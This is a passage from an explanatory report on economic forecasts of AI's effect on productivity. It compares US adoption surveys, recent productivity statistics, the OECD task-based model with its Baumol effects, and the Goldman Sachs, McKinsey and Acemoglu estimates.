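|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | United States | September 2023 | 3.7% | Tabarrok |
| Producing goods or services | United States | Late 2025 | About 10% | Tabarrok |
| Any business function | United States | November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| Any business function | United States | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
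| Any business function | United States, 250 or more staff | October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Paying for an AI product or service | United States | September 2026 | More than half | FRED Blog |
| Active use, according to executives | United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

The payments data appear to come from Ramp, a provider of company cards whose customers may buy new software more readily than other firms. The census includes businesses with fewer than five staff, which helps explain its lower figures.

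The older census question, which asks whether firms use AI to produce goods or services, gives the best comparison with the OECD paths. The share that do rose by about 3 percentage points a year until late 2025. At that pace it would reach about 37% by 2034, close to the medium path. The slow path, which ends at 23%, now looks too pessimistic because growth would have to slow to about 1.5 points a year. The 60% path would need an average of more than 5 points a year. Use in any business function is rising faster than that, but it includes the casual use that the OECD team wants to exclude.

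The share of firms using AI is only a rough measure of how much work AI affects. Large firms adopt AI more often, so adopters make up a larger share of the economy than of firms. Svanberg and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers. But a firm can count as an adopter while using AI very little. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey use AI regularly, yet Yotzov and colleagues put their average use at only 1.5 hours a week.

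### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the full year was lower, at 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is still about twice the 1% a year that Aghion and Bunel show for 2008 to 2017. If AI had caused the whole difference, it would already be adding about 1.1 percentage points a year, near the top of the OECD team's range.

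The adoption figures make that unlikely. If use in core functions rises by 3 percentage points a year and 40% of tasks are exposed, the OECD formula gives:

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.0036, or 0.36%

That is the TFP gain for one year. With the extra investment that usually follows, labour productivity would rise by about 0.5%, less than half the difference. US productivity also grew by 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, before generative AI, so a year of 2.1% growth could have happened without it.

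Quarterly figures are too noisy to settle the matter. Newsroom America reported growth of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026, but by November the figure was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The 0.7-point revision is larger than the effect the formula implies.

Comparing industries doesn't help much either. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3% in the third quarter, which fits the idea that AI mainly helps office work. But it grew by 1.9% in the second quarter, faster than the first estimate for business as a whole. Installing the computers that run AI can also raise labour productivity, even if firms don't yet use AI to work more efficiently.

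In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the past three years. If firms were of equal size, the remaining tenth would need gains averaging 10% to raise overall productivity by 1%. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percentage points a year. That is close to the bottom of the OECD team's range for the United States, but several times what Acemoglu's estimate implies.

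## From separate tasks to the whole economy

AI may help a law firm a lot but a farm hardly at all. The gain to the whole economy then depends on what the law firm sells to other businesses and on how much more legal work people want once it gets cheaper. Acemoglu leaves these links between industries out of his calculation. The OECD team models them, and Goldman Sachs uses a different method.

### The OECD model

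Filippucci and colleagues first calculate a gain for each industry, by multiplying the task-level gain by the industry's exposure and the adoption rate. For an industry with half its tasks exposed, the slow adoption path gives this gain over ten years:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 0.0345, or 3.45%

With 40% adoption, the gain is 6%. In a column about their 2024 paper, *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief report ten-year gains of 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining and 15–20% in information technology, finance and professional services. If 80% of an industry's tasks are exposed, 40% adoption yields only 9.6%, so a gain of 15–20% would require about 63–83% of its firms to use AI.

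The model then accounts for gains that spread through cheaper inputs. Suppose a builder spends $60 on its own staff and equipment and $40 on legal and design services. AI lets both the builder and its suppliers do the same work with 10% fewer inputs. The services now cost $36, which lowers the builder's costs to $96, and the builder's own 10% saving reduces that to $86.40. The total saving is 13.6%, although the builder and its suppliers each cut their inputs by only 10%.

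Finally, the model subtracts the Baumol effect, the drag on growth when sectors with slow productivity growth become a larger share of the economy. The slides give the example of US computer and electronics manufacturing during the last technology boom. Between 1995 and 2007, the industry's TFP rose by about 800%, but its share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Its products became so much cheaper that people spent a smaller share of their income on them, and further improvements therefore added less to overall growth.

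The size of the drag depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. At an elasticity of one, they buy enough extra to keep each sector's share of spending constant, and there is no drag. The drag appears below one, because spending shifts towards the sectors that have not improved, while above one it shifts towards those that have, which raises growth.

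### Why keeping workers in place makes the drag worse

In the appendix to their 2026 article, Filippucci and colleagues show that growth would be lower if workers stayed in fast-improving sectors instead of moving to slow ones. Standard productivity accounts suggest the opposite, treating this movement as a cause of weak growth, because they ignore the change in prices.

They use a simple model in which labour is the only input. Let g be the growth of productivity in the fast sector relative to the slow one, and σ the elasticity of substitution. Spending on the fast sector relative to the slow one is then multiplied by:

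g^(σ − 1) if workers can move between sectors

g^((σ − 1)/σ) if they cannot

When σ is below one, the second expression is smaller, so the fast sector's share shrinks more if workers can't leave it.

For example, take an economy with two sectors of equal size, legal services and personal care. AI doubles productivity in legal services and does nothing for care. The model gives these results:

| Elasticity | Can workers move? | Price of legal services relative to care | Legal services' share of spending | Rise in total output |
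|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either way | Half | 50% | 41% |
| 0.5 | Yes | Half | 41% | 37% |
| 0.5 | No | A quarter | 33% | 33% |

In the last row, all the lawyers stay and produce twice as much. Clients don't want that much more legal work, so its price has to fall to a quarter of its earlier level before they will buy it all. If some of the lawyers could become carers, the economy would produce fewer contracts and more care, and people would value the added care more than the lost contracts.

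### The five scenarios

The 2024 paper combines these assumptions in five scenarios. The first three, which are the main ones, produce the published range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. In the table, "flexible" means that demand responds to prices and that labour and capital can move between sectors. "Rigid" means that demand hardly responds to prices and that labour and capital stay where they are.

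| Scenario | Task-level gain | Exposure | Adoption after ten years | Economy | Effect on annual TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low adoption | 30% | Baseline | 23% | Flexible | 0.25 points |
| 2. High adoption | 30% | Expanded capabilities | 40% | Flexible | 0.6 points |
| 3. Uneven adoption | 30% | Expanded capabilities | 40% on average, higher in knowledge-intensive sectors | Rigid | Less than scenario 2, because of the Baumol effect |
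| 4. Concentrated gains | 100% in the most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | Baseline | 40% | Rigid | The Baumol effect removes a third of the gain |
| 5. AI with robotics | 30% | Expanded capabilities and physical tasks | 40% | Rigid | More than the main scenarios, with no Baumol effect |

The gain in scenario 2 is 2.4 times the gain in scenario 1. Adoption is 1.74 times as high in scenario 2, which explains about 60% of the difference on a logarithmic scale, and the wider exposure measure explains most of the rest. How an economy adjusts matters less than either factor unless the gains are very concentrated.

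The team modelled scenario 4 on the boom that began in the mid-1990s, when a few technology industries improved enormously. In scenario 5, robots bring the gains to farms, building sites and warehouses as well as offices. No sector falls far behind, so the Baumol effect disappears even in a rigid economy.

US data since 2022 look somewhat like the uneven scenarios. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, a bulletin from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the recent rise in productivity growth. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but AI adoption explains little of the change in how much each industry contributes to the total. So far, the gains are concentrated mostly for reasons other than AI.

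Changes in the mix of industries could even add to growth. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that such shifts will give annual growth a lasting boost of 0.04 percentage points, because productivity was already growing faster in the sectors most exposed to AI. Overall, the group forecasts that AI will raise TFP by only 1.5% by 2035, which is more than twice Acemoglu's total but well below the figure of about 2.5% in the OECD team's lowest scenario.

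### The rise from 0.6 to 0.9

In their 2026 article, Filippucci and colleagues apply the model to 65 US industries and find that AI could raise annual TFP growth by up to 0.9 percentage points. They conclude that the Baumol effect slows growth only slightly if either buyers switch readily enough between sectors or labour and capital can move freely between them.

A smaller Baumol effect can't explain the increase since 2024, because the earlier top figure of 0.6 already came from a scenario with almost no drag. The task-level gain hasn't changed either and is still 30%. The likeliest cause is the faster adoption path from the G7 paper, which reaches 60% of firms instead of 40%:

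0.6 × (60 ÷ 40) = 0.9

Filippucci and colleagues put the top of the G7 range for labour productivity growth from AI at 1.3 percentage points a year, equivalent to about 0.87 points of total factor productivity growth. This new maximum depends on businesses taking up AI about as fast as people took up mobile phones.

### From TFP to labour productivity

The OECD team's labour productivity figures are 1.5 times its TFP figures because of capital deepening. When AI makes a business more productive, an additional machine or office earns more than it used to, so the business invests until the return on new capital falls back to its old level.

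At that point, capital has grown by as much as output, as in Acemoglu's simple case. The OECD team's multiplier of 1.5 implies a capital share of one-third, lower than the 0.43 Acemoglu uses to get 1.75. Because Acemoglu's multiplier is larger, this step does not explain why the OECD's labour productivity forecast is higher.

The multiplier describes the long run, after all the investment has taken place. If adoption follows an S-shaped path, many firms will start using AI late in the decade and still be investing when it ends. The estimate of 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity may therefore be somewhat too high for the first ten years, even if the TFP figures are right.

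### The Goldman Sachs method

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published the Goldman Sachs estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They took 39 types of work activity from the O*NET database and judged that AI could automate 13 of them, up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale. Working out the interest cost of a new building is a 4, while ruling on a complicated motion in court is a 6. They excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work, with the share ranging from 46% in office support to 1% in cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds.

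The bank's economists then sorted jobs into three groups. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks, and these jobs make up 7% of employment. Another 63% of workers would keep their jobs and become more productive, and the remaining 30% would see no effect.

Most of the forecast comes from the 63%. If AI displaced nobody, the estimate would fall only from 1.5 points a year to 1.2. Displacement adds the other 0.3 points because the economists expect most displaced workers to find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. If AI does the work of seven people in every hundred and those seven produce nearly as much elsewhere, total output rises by almost 7%.

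To estimate the gain for people who keep their jobs, Goldman Sachs relied on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. The median gain was 2.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or about 29% over ten years. This is close to the OECD team's 30%, but Goldman Sachs applies its figure to everything a worker does, while the OECD team applies its figure only to exposed tasks in firms that use AI.

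The firm studies are also weaker evidence than the experiments, because firms that adopt new technology early are often better managed and might have grown faster than other firms even without it. Hatzius and his colleagues caution that results for older AI are hard to extrapolate to generative AI.

Their forecast varies widely with the assumptions. AI that could handle only the simplest tasks would add 0.3 points a year, and AI that could handle tasks of difficulty 6 would add 2.9. Spreading the same gains over 20 years would halve the annual figure.

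The bank's ten-year period begins only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers reached that point about 20 years after the breakthrough. On the OECD team's medium path, adoption is still at 40% after ten years, so the bank's period would not have begun. The bank's 1.5 points and the OECD's 0.4 to 0.9 could both be right, since they may apply to different decades.

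Goldman Sachs also has a forecast for specific years, in which AI adds 0.4 percentage points to US GDP growth by 2034. That is at the bottom of the OECD team's labour productivity range, and the average for the decade will be lower if the effect builds up gradually. So the bank is no more optimistic than the OECD team over the same years.

In 2024 Goldman Sachs attributed more than 80% of the gap between its forecast and Acemoglu's to his smaller share of affected tasks and to his leaving out new tasks and the output of re-employed workers. But the bank's 25% is the share of tasks that AI could automate, while Acemoglu's 4.6% is the share on which he expects firms to find AI profitable within ten years. His comparable figure is 20%, close to the bank's, so they disagree mainly about how soon businesses will use AI.

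Historical evidence partly supports both views on re-employment. Hatzius and colleagues cite research showing that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They also cite a study in which Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that technology created work about as fast as it displaced workers until around 1980 but has displaced them faster since. If displaced workers take years to find new jobs, output per employed worker can still rise, but GDP rises less.

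### McKinsey's two ranges

McKinsey's forecasts in *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) also start from the hours of work that machines could take over. In these forecasts, generative AI alone adds 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040, and all automation, including robots, adds 0.5 to 3.4 points. The low estimate of 0.5 is well below the 1.5 points that Acemoglu quotes for GDP growth.

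Both ranges run from slow to fast adoption. They also depend on people using the hours they save for other work, at least as productively as they worked in 2022. A company that automates an hour of paperwork and finds nothing else for the employee to do gains no output. The OECD formula relies on a similar assumption, though less explicitly, because it counts every hour saved as a gain in TFP.

### What Acemoglu leaves out

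Critics object that Acemoglu counts only the gains from automating tasks and helping workers with existing ones. He leaves out deeper automation, in which AI improves work that machines already do, such as controlling a production line. He expects little from this because generative AI mostly affects office work that earlier machines had not automated.

He also leaves out most new tasks. He thinks companies are currently more interested in replacing workers than in creating useful work for them, and that some of the new work, such as manipulative advertising, would raise GDP while making people worse off. New work can matter a great deal, since 60% of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, but those occupations took some eighty years to accumulate and his forecast covers only ten.

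Faster research is the most serious omission, because it could raise the growth rate for much longer. In a paper for *AI and Productivity*, a 2026 American Economic Association conference session, Martin Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb saved labour, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The electric dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive. They find generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. However, they point out that past growth already includes the effect of steady improvements in computing, so AI will raise growth only if it adds more than those did.

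Filippo Bontadini and colleagues presented an estimate of the research effect at the same session. Their model has one sector that produces innovations, such as software and designs, and another that uses them. AI makes the first sector more productive, which gives the second more innovations to use. They estimate that this will raise annual labour productivity growth by up to 1 percentage point in the US and about 0.3 in Europe.

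They argue that the effect is already visible, because software and software research accounted for half of US productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. This is weak evidence of an effect from AI. Most software has nothing to do with AI, and ChatGPT appeared only near the end of the period. The estimate that research could add 1 point also assumes that recent trends in investment and productivity will continue.

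Some factors the forecasts leave out would lower them. In another paper for the American Economic Association session, Kristina McElheran and colleagues used census data from 2017 and 2021 to study US manufacturers. Factories, especially older ones, became less productive when they first adopted industrial AI, and the gains came later. In the OECD formula, a firm gets the full gain as soon as it adopts AI. If offices go through a similar dip, firms that adopt late in the decade could reduce measured productivity before they raise it.

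Acemoglu ignored faster science because he thought it would not matter on a large scale within ten years. AI systems solved several long-open problems in mathematics and computer science in 2026, so there is now little reason to doubt that they can do research. But the delay between a discovery and its use could still keep faster science from mattering within that period. A new proof adds nothing to TFP until someone uses it to make a product better or cheaper, and a new drug or material also needs trials and factories. Better software can reach millions of users within months, so if faster science does raise productivity before 2034, the gains are most likely to start in software.
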